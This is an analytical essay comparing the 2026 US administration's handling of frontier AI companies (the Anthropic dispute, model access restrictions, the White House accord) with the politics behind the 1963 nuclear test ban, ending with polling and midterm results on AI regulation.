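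The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The early rulings went in opposite directions:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for criticising it in public.
- On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during an armed conflict.

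Anthropic could therefore work for civilian agencies but not for the department. Neither ruling was final, and the two sides were still fighting in court that August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. (The Center is a think tank close to the Democratic Party.)

Hegseth could exclude Anthropic but could not make it drop its conditions. The company had enough other customers to manage without the military, and in November it raised a record sum from investors. The department could still get AI after Anthropic refused, because a rival was ready to take its place, as other contractors were when Google gave up Project Maven.

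### Deciding who can use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to only about 50 companies. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific legal authority to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, but its relations with the government were already poor.

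Trump formalized the government's role on 2 June with an order under which companies could voluntarily let officials vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The text ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone, possibly because export controls restrict what foreigners can use and an online service has trouble telling who is foreign.

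OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration approved a general launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounted to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway to keep good relations with the government, since the delay was under two weeks. Anthropic's restriction did not last either, and the company had publicly released a newer version of Fable by November.

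On 4 August, the leading companies agreed at the White House to a fuller framework for reviewing models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it and that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

### The request to pause cryptography research

OpenAI and Anthropic each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government before announcing the findings. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause this research. The agency wanted a small team to coordinate with it on any further work (Digg, 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*).

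In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, though they may have agreed to more in private.

The NSA probably knows better than either company which government systems the weaknesses expose. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third could too, and a pause by these two would mostly give people time to replace vulnerable systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

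### The White House accord

The one-page accord of 29 September is officially titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

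Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control inside each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and their alignment, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
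2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams that run the controls.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

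Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. If an auditor tells a company's board committee that its controls do not work, and the directors decide to do nothing, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to fine it or stop the model. The company's reputation could suffer, but only if the public finds out. Board oversight is weakest where one person has the most control. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

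The FTC comes closest to being an outside enforcer because it can sue companies whose public promises mislead consumers. It might be able to treat a broken promise under the accord as deception, but its chairman would have to choose to bring the case and would need evidence from inside the company.

Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei also called it "a start". Sacks, who did not sign it, sounded more satisfied. He announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, as Basu reported. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, found that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also quote Alex Pascal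 of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord did get public promises from Musk and Zuckerberg, who had both pressed Trump to cancel an earlier version of his June order.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's changes of tone

At the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A president can assign officials to such a body, but he cannot give it power over companies beyond what Congress has given the executive branch. The task force can advise Trump to use his existing tools, so companies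 may listen to it.

Trump's public position shifted several times that autumn, according to reports by the Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg:

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax" |
| 29 September | He will "never stifle" the growth of AI, but companies "have to self-police" |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China |
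| 19 November | AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

Trump came to accept that AI has dangers, but he never endorsed strict rules. His words are a poor guide to what his government does, since the Commerce Department had already cut off public access to two models in June.

### How much was Trump's own choice

Greenstein's test is to ask how others in the same position would have acted. On Mythos, they might have done much the same. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) argues that AI had become too dangerous for any administration to ignore, even one committed to leaving companies alone. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes Trump's approach, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against the model. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* makes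 a similar argument about the June order.

But the strength of that order depended on particular people. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled hours before, after Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk intervened, according to X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026). The trade publication PPC Land reports that the draft gave the government 90 days to review a model and the final order gave it 30. The lobbying therefore seems to have delayed the order by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds. Companies would have lobbied any president, but another president might not have listened to these three men.

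A Democratic president would probably not have needed the June order, because Biden's 2023 order already made companies share the results of safety tests. Any Republican who won in 2024 would have been under pressure to revoke Biden's order, as Trump did, because the party's platform promised to do so. In its fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still praised Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

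Rivalry with China would also have limited any president. Trump described the race as having no "second place". In the week before the accord, he and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters he had not wanted to cooperate much: "Why would I want to do anything?" A president more worried about accidents might have asked Xi for more, though nobody knows whether Xi would have agreed.

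The approaching election probably explains some of the timing. Voters were worried about AI, and people in both parties opposed new data centres near their homes. Trump said the executives at the September meeting had also agreed to give local schools more money or help reduce energy costs. If he had softened his tone only for the campaign, we would expect him to harden it afterwards. He did speak against robust regulation about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this is weak evidence because he was addressing foreign leaders.

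Trump's personal choice is clearest in the dispute with Anthropic. Any president might have wanted fewer restrictions on military use, but customers who dislike a supplier's terms usually buy from someone else. Trump and Hegseth went much further, and Judge Lin thought they had probably done so to retaliate.

Trump also influenced other politicians. Transformer reports that after he signed the June order, Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risks, urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk", and an industry-funded campaign group began to endorse regulation. A less dominant party leader might not have had this effect. But Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

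### Whether one official should have this much power

Speed is the main argument for giving one official this much power. The government restricted Mythos about two months after Anthropic announced it, while Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by early December. Voters also choose the president, but not Altman or Amodei. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that affect national security.

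The electoral argument is weaker in Trump's case. He campaigned on repealing Biden's safety order, so voters hardly gave him a mandate to review models. The Constitution also bars him from being elected again.

A government check can reduce mistakes even if officials judge no better than companies. Suppose a company and the government each have a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a model, and a release needs both to agree. If their errors are independent, both will approve a dangerous model about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one will wrongly hold back a safe model 29 per cent of the time. If officials approve whatever an ally submits, the risk of releasing a dangerous model from that company stays at 16 per cent.

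The Center for American Progress argues that secret rules could allow this kind of favouritism. The government could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. A president could also block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but secrecy would make real ones hard to detect. Some researchers also fear that a head of government could use AI to seize control outright.

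A president can act quickly to stop a dangerous model, but he can also quickly change his mind, as Trump did in May. A company that expects a rule to be dropped has little reason to spend money following it.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, as long as they disclose the decision, companies can challenge it in court and perhaps Congress can overrule it. A president could then still act within days, but would find it harder to use the power to punish an enemy or help a friend. In its letter asking Trump to publish the August framework, ARI pointed out that lawmakers need to see it to write such safeguards into law.

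## The 1963 nuclear test ban: leaders' choice or public pressure

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. Governments have declassified much of the record on the treaty, whereas the papers that would show why Trump acted as he did in 2026 will probably stay closed for years. The leaders reached the 1963 agreement after nearly a decade of protest, so the case allows a fairly direct comparison of leaders' choice and public pressure as explanations.

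### From Bravo to the treaty

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers expected. Radioactive fallout made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one crew member. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They also cite a tentative official estimate that fallout from the decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

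The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if the other nuclear powers did too. A joint moratorium began that autumn and lasted nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how domestic pressure to resume testing and doubts about detecting violations hampered the talks on a permanent ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

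In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the treaty after only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France and China did not sign.

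### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Kennedy, Khrushchev and most activists had wanted to ban every test. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

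American officials at first wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to check one in five unexplained tremors. By 1963 they were asking for seven, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. A rough calculation shows how much the number mattered. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, the Soviet Union hid five tests among them, and inspectors chose sites at random:

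| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one hidden test |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 3 | 14% |

Inspectors could have improved these odds by using intelligence to decide where to look, and even a modest chance of being caught might have deterred cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with one.

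A scientific mistake had made underground tests seem harder to detect than they were. In January 1959, Eisenhower's science advisers announced that these tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The advisers relied on Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that Americans took several years to find the error. If there were only 50 unexplained tremors a year, seven inspections would have had a 53 per cent chance of catching one of the five tests.

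The US government's history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, attributes the failure to ban all tests to the dispute over verification. But the Senate was a second obstacle. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989) reports a private survey of senators in spring 1963, which found that a comprehensive ban would fall ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The Senate approved the limited treaty with 14 votes to spare. Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, Kennedy might not have been able to get a comprehensive ban through the Senate.

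### The case that leaders decided

Khrushchev changed his position more than anyone else. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States proposed a ban that would still allow underground tests, and he rejected it each time. He accepted it in the summer of 1963. Burr and Montford's account of the declassified record suggests two reasons: the missile crisis had made both sides keener to reduce the danger of war, and Soviet relations with China were breaking down. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for Kennedy in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only nation refusing to cooperate on a "highly emotional subject".

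Kennedy also wanted a ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a motive that had little to do with fallout. China was close to building a bomb, and he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He hoped that a ban would put pressure on these countries not to test. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that, since the 1950s, American officials had seen a ban as a way to stop proliferation.

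British prime minister Harold Macmillan kept looking for ways to restart the talks. He helped arrange the Geneva meeting of scientists in 1958, flew to Washington when negotiations stalled the next year, and exchanged private letters with Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963. He was willing to accept weaker inspections than the Americans were, but he could not make them agree.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban and an end to American atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, describes it as the catalyst for the treaty. But Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so Khrushchev must already have agreed to them. The speech may still have helped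 persuade him to accept a limited ban a few weeks later.

Harriman's negotiation took only 12 days, partly because he was disciplined. Khrushchev wanted to link the treaty to a non-aggression pact between East and West, but Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, mostly avoided the issue. Harriman's job was also easier than that speed suggests, because American diplomats had presented a detailed draft in 1962 that was close to the final text.

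Other accounts give more credit to scientific advice. In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that by the end of the year the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon. A ban would preserve that lead, which gave Eisenhower a military argument to use against the Pentagon. The panel also thought that inspectors and monitoring stations could detect most violations. Graham considers this finding flawed and says Eisenhower became more cautious after learning that it rested on a single series of tests.

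Another American president would probably have acted as Kennedy did, since Eisenhower, a Republican, had offered much the same treaty in April 1959. It seems less likely that another Soviet leader would have acted as Khrushchev did, because the Soviet military wanted to keep testing and he had to win over the rest of the leadership even to allow two or three inspections. Nobody knows whether a different leader would have considered the quarrel with China a good enough reason to sign.

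### The case that the public decided

The campaign against testing began with scientists and spread widely. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Two months earlier, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. In May 1960, thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York. Women Strike for Peace began in November 1961, when women in many American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate. In Britain, marches to or from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

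Foreign governments added to the pressure. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing soon after Bravo. Eight non-aligned countries later joined five from each military bloc at the talks in Geneva, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. The non-aligned countries had no bombs to give up, but both superpowers wanted their support.

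The archives show that this pressure reached the top of the American government. In a private meeting in May 1954, Eisenhower complained that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told advisers in April 1958 that refusing arms control could cost the United States allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain. He asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation". Neither man was trying to please protesters in these conversations, so the remarks are better evidence of the pressure's effect than their public statements.

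Some officials later gave the movement most of the credit. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, wrote of "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world, according to History News Network. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling had done the most to push the president towards the treaty. Wiesner saw the decisions up close, but he was speaking in hindsight and had long wanted a ban himself.

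The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower claim. His *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) objects that research on arms control often treats the public either as an obstacle or as an audience that follows its leaders. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), a later summary of his research, concludes that protest made Eisenhower give priority to a test ban, which had not appealed to him at first. Knopf finds that protest had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began, but could matter again when the Senate had to approve the result.

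### What the baby teeth could have shown by 1963

The best-known story about public pressure is that of the St Louis baby tooth survey. In December 1958, scientists and citizens there began collecting baby teeth to measure their strontium-90, a radioactive substance found in fallout. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium, so children who drank contaminated milk stored it in their bones and teeth. The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, and children who sent in a tooth received a badge. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and the US Public Health Service paid for the laboratory with a grant of $197,454, according to the survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*.

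The survey eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Its most quoted result is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950 (*Incisors in the heartland*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) says the study "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign the treaty.

The timing rules out part of that story. Children usually start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured the teeth of children born in 1963 until around 1969. Kennedy could have known only the early results, which covered children born in the 1950s and did show strontium-90 rising. Even PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, which presents the findings as an influence on him, says he was "already seeking a test ban treaty" and that the survey's information went to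 Wiesner. Burr and Montford list four concerns that drove the American position: world opinion, pressure from allies, Soviet weapons and the spread of the bomb. The tooth findings may have contributed to world opinion, but that is a much smaller role than persuading Kennedy.

### What the polls measured

American opinion appears to swing wildly between 1954 and 1963:

| Date | Question | Answer |
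|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes |
| April 1957 | Stop if every other nation, including Russia, stops? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958 | Should the United States stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| Late 1959 | Continue the joint moratorium? | 77% yes |
| September 1961, Minnesota only | Approve of resuming tests after Russia did? | 89% yes |
| July 1963 | Favour a test ban agreement with Russia? | 73% yes, 17% no |
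| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% yes, 18% no |

The first and fifth results come from Graham, and the 1959 figure comes from historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gives Gallup's wording for 1957, 1958 and August 1963. The remaining result comes from Harris's *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (1963). That result includes 26 per cent who would support a ban only on conditions such as inspection.

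Graham examined 42 national polls and found that most of the swings in opinion disappear once we separate questions about stopping tests alone from questions about an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union. Americans consistently opposed stopping alone and favoured an agreement, which about two-thirds supported on average throughout the 1950s and early 1960s. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as their reason for ending tests or supporting a ban.

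Graham therefore argues that activists chose the wrong message. In 1956, the editor Norman Cousins helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, to campaign on halting hydrogen bomb tests. Stevenson failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too, and Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided and won easily. Graham thinks this set back the administration's existing work on a joint ban. His criticism applies more to Stevenson than to SANE, whose first advertisement asked all countries to stop testing.

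Kennedy may not have known how popular a joint ban was when he decided to pursue a limited treaty. A former member of his staff told Graham that the president learned this later, from the reactions of crowds. Graham is slightly wrong that the pollster Louis Harris began asking about it only after negotiators had agreed on the text, because Harris published his 73 per cent figure on 8 July, a week before the talks opened. By then the choice of a limited ban was largely settled, so the poll cannot explain it. Some advisers thought Kennedy regretted not negotiating a full ban, but better polling would not have removed the dispute over inspections.

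### How one activist worked with both leaders

The role of Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and helped found SANE, makes it difficult to separate the leaders' choice from public pressure, because he promoted policy both in public and in private. In late 1962, Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Kennedy asked him to use the visit to tell Khrushchev that he wanted peace and a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban.

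The talks then stalled because Khrushchev believed the Americans had promised to accept two to four inspections. He had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to allow two or three, so Kennedy's demand for more made Khrushchev look foolish. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After six hours with Cousins, Khrushchev accepted that it had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins returned and proposed the speech that Kennedy gave at American University, and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on Cousins's draft.

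The evidence for Cousins' part in the speech is strong. His letter of 30 April proposing it is in the Kennedy Library, and Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote that the State Department would never have suggested such a speech. The evidence for what he achieved with Khrushchev is weaker, because Wittner's account of their conversations relies heavily on Cousins' own memoir. The historian Peter Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, says Cousins made the thaw between Kennedy and Khrushchev possible. That is hard to establish, since Kennedy and Macmillan were also writing to Khrushchev directly. Pietrobon (2025), in *Peacemaker in the Cold War*, makes a more modest claim, that Cousins was a pioneer of what diplomats now call Track II, in which private citizens try to influence relations between governments.

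Scientists also argued about the ban both inside and outside the government. Bethe and Wiesner supported it from inside, and Pauling supported it from outside. Edward Teller, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, opposed it both inside and outside the government. The advisers belonged to the epistemic community that Adler studied. American and Soviet scientists also discussed the ban at the Pugwash conferences, where they could speak less formally than diplomats.

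### Winning the Senate

Kennedy needed public support most after the negotiations ended. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, had argued in April that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead. If they had told the Senate to reject the treaty, it would probably have failed. According to the Acronym Institute (2007), Kennedy discussed their opposition with McNamara and the Chiefs' chairman on 9 July, days before Harriman's talks began, in a meeting that he recorded. The Chiefs eventually accepted the treaty on several conditions, including extensive underground testing and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests.

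At this stage, Kennedy was using public pressure as much as responding to it. He encouraged a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely organised. The committee lobbied senators, and Cousins debated Teller on television. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the Harris poll.

It worked, though public support was not the only reason. In September, Richard Russell and John Stennis, two Democrats with influence on military matters, still opposed the treaty. *Test-Ban Treaty* (The Press, 1963) reported that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, expected a letter from Kennedy to calm senators who thought the ban might favour Russia. Graham counts 23 senators who had regularly voted against Kennedy on related issues. With about a dozen more, they could have blocked the treaty, but only 19 senators voted no. Graham thinks the polls showed the others that they had nothing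 to gain from a fight. The concessions to the Chiefs also gave these senators a military reason to vote yes, so we cannot tell from the vote alone whether the polls or the concessions mattered more.

Popular accounts exaggerate how hard it was to win over the public. Waging Nonviolence (2013) says that polls in August showed 80 per cent against the treaty, but Gallup found 61 per cent in favour that month. The JFK Library's claim that Kennedy "convinced a fearful public" also overstates his influence, because Harris had found a large majority for a ban before there was a treaty.

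### Why the treaty came in 1963

The dates fit Knopf's view of the 1958 moratorium reasonably well. Pauling's petition and SANE's advertisement appeared within a year of it, and Wittner considers public concern a key cause. But the uproar over Bravo began in 1954, and Eisenhower rejected a test ban that June. Other things also changed before the moratorium. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large weapons underground. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing first, and Lewis Strauss, the administration's strongest opponent of a ban, left the Atomic Energy Commission. Protest seems to have been one of several causes, and it took years to have an effect.

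Public pressure is a much weaker explanation for why the treaty came five years later. If roughly two-thirds of Americans had wanted a joint ban since the mid-1950s, that support alone cannot explain why the governments agreed in 1963 and not in 1959. Graham finds little sign that the missile crisis changed opinion on a ban, although it made people more afraid of war. But Khrushchev was now willing to accept the offer he had previously refused. The two superpowers had also just finished a huge round of atmospheric tests, which probably made it easier for both to stop.

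The collapse of the moratorium shows the limits of protest even more clearly. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, but Khrushchev could still end it. Either superpower could refuse to stop testing, and protesters could put direct pressure on only one of them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is critical of disarmament campaigns, argues that they affect democracies much more than dictatorships.

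But the movement may have influenced Khrushchev indirectly. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly because so many people cared about testing that China would look bad for refusing to sign. Public pressure had also helped start the negotiations that produced a draft treaty, so one was ready when the leaders wanted an agreement. Without the protests, Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have looked for a way to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis, but they could easily have chosen something other than a test ban.

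### Why protest faded while testing continued

Boyer reports that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and that some of the weapons were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The New York Review of Books later called the treaty a "bonanza for the military", because underground tests helped perfect missiles with several warheads. Yet protest collapsed. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

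Wittner accepts in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that popular pressure fell once fallout was no longer a major worry. This is compatible with Graham's finding that few people gave fallout as their reason for supporting a ban, because a small minority of the public can supply a movement's members. Atmospheric tests had given journalists fallout to report and parents a reason to fear for their children's milk, which underground tests did not.

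Boyer's other explanations are that the treaty looked like the start of disarmament, officials promoted nuclear power as a blessing, and strategy became so technical that ordinary people felt unable to discuss it. The Vietnam War later drew many activists away, but it cannot explain the student group's collapse, which came a year before American combat units arrived there. Relations between the superpowers also improved after 1963, so people had some reason to be less afraid even though both arsenals were growing.

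Whatever the mix of causes, the campaign for a full ban lost most of its public support just as the Joint Chiefs of Staff secured a promise of more underground tests. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996. The United States signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

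## How voters, courts and local communities limit AI companies

Opponents of nuclear tests had to persuade heads of government, because only governments tested bombs. People who want to restrain an AI company have more ways to do it:

| Route | What people put in | What can come out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Votes and donations | New laws and investigations | Voters care more about other subjects, and a president can veto laws |
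| State law | Pressure on state legislators | Rules for companies that do business there | Lobbying, a governor's veto or a federal law that overrides the state's |
| Private lawsuits | Evidence of an injury | Damages and internal documents | The harm has usually happened already |
| Attorneys general | Complaints, and votes in most states | Lawsuits and conditions on company deals | They have to use existing law, which mostly protects consumers |
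| Local planning | Votes and objections | A refused or delayed data centre | The company can build elsewhere |
| Consumer choice | Money spent on a product | Lower sales for a careless company | Customers cannot see how careful a company is |

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more control over AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Oddly, the more drastic measure was more popular. Austin does not give the wording or the sample, but if one question covered both kinds of pause, people who mainly wanted to stop data centres may have raised the second figure.

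Other polls come with more detail. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran the one in Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Fox News polled voters for Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram covered a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) used a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. The questions below are paraphrases except for the words in quotation marks:

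| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release? | 68% yes |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
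| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

People seem to support safety standards even when told of a drawback. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. *Proceed with Caution*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, found that voters would sacrifice some speed for safety but were not ready to stop innovation entirely.

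Polls also seem to disagree about which level of government should act. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead, 52 per cent chose the federal government. People can trust their state more and still think that a national problem needs a national law, so both sides of the argument over state laws can find a poll to quote. (Public Citizen campaigns for regulation.)

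### Why agreement does not always become votes

A voter's support for a policy affects an election only if the candidates differ on it, she knows they do, and she cares enough to change her vote or turn out because of it. Suppose 640 of a district's 1,000 voters want stricter AI rules and 360 do not. One candidate supports the rules and the other opposes them. If 5 per cent of the supporters would switch to the first candidate over AI, she gains 32 votes. If 15 per cent of the opponents would switch to her rival, perhaps because they build data centres for a living, she loses 54. She ends up with 22 fewer votes, even though 64 per cent of voters agree with her on the rules.

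In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Someone who wanted slower development therefore had no obvious party to vote for. When the Pew Research Center asked voters to rate 16 issues before the midterms, the economy came first and AI came 11th, according to *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (Huang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

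### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress easily. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts them at 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

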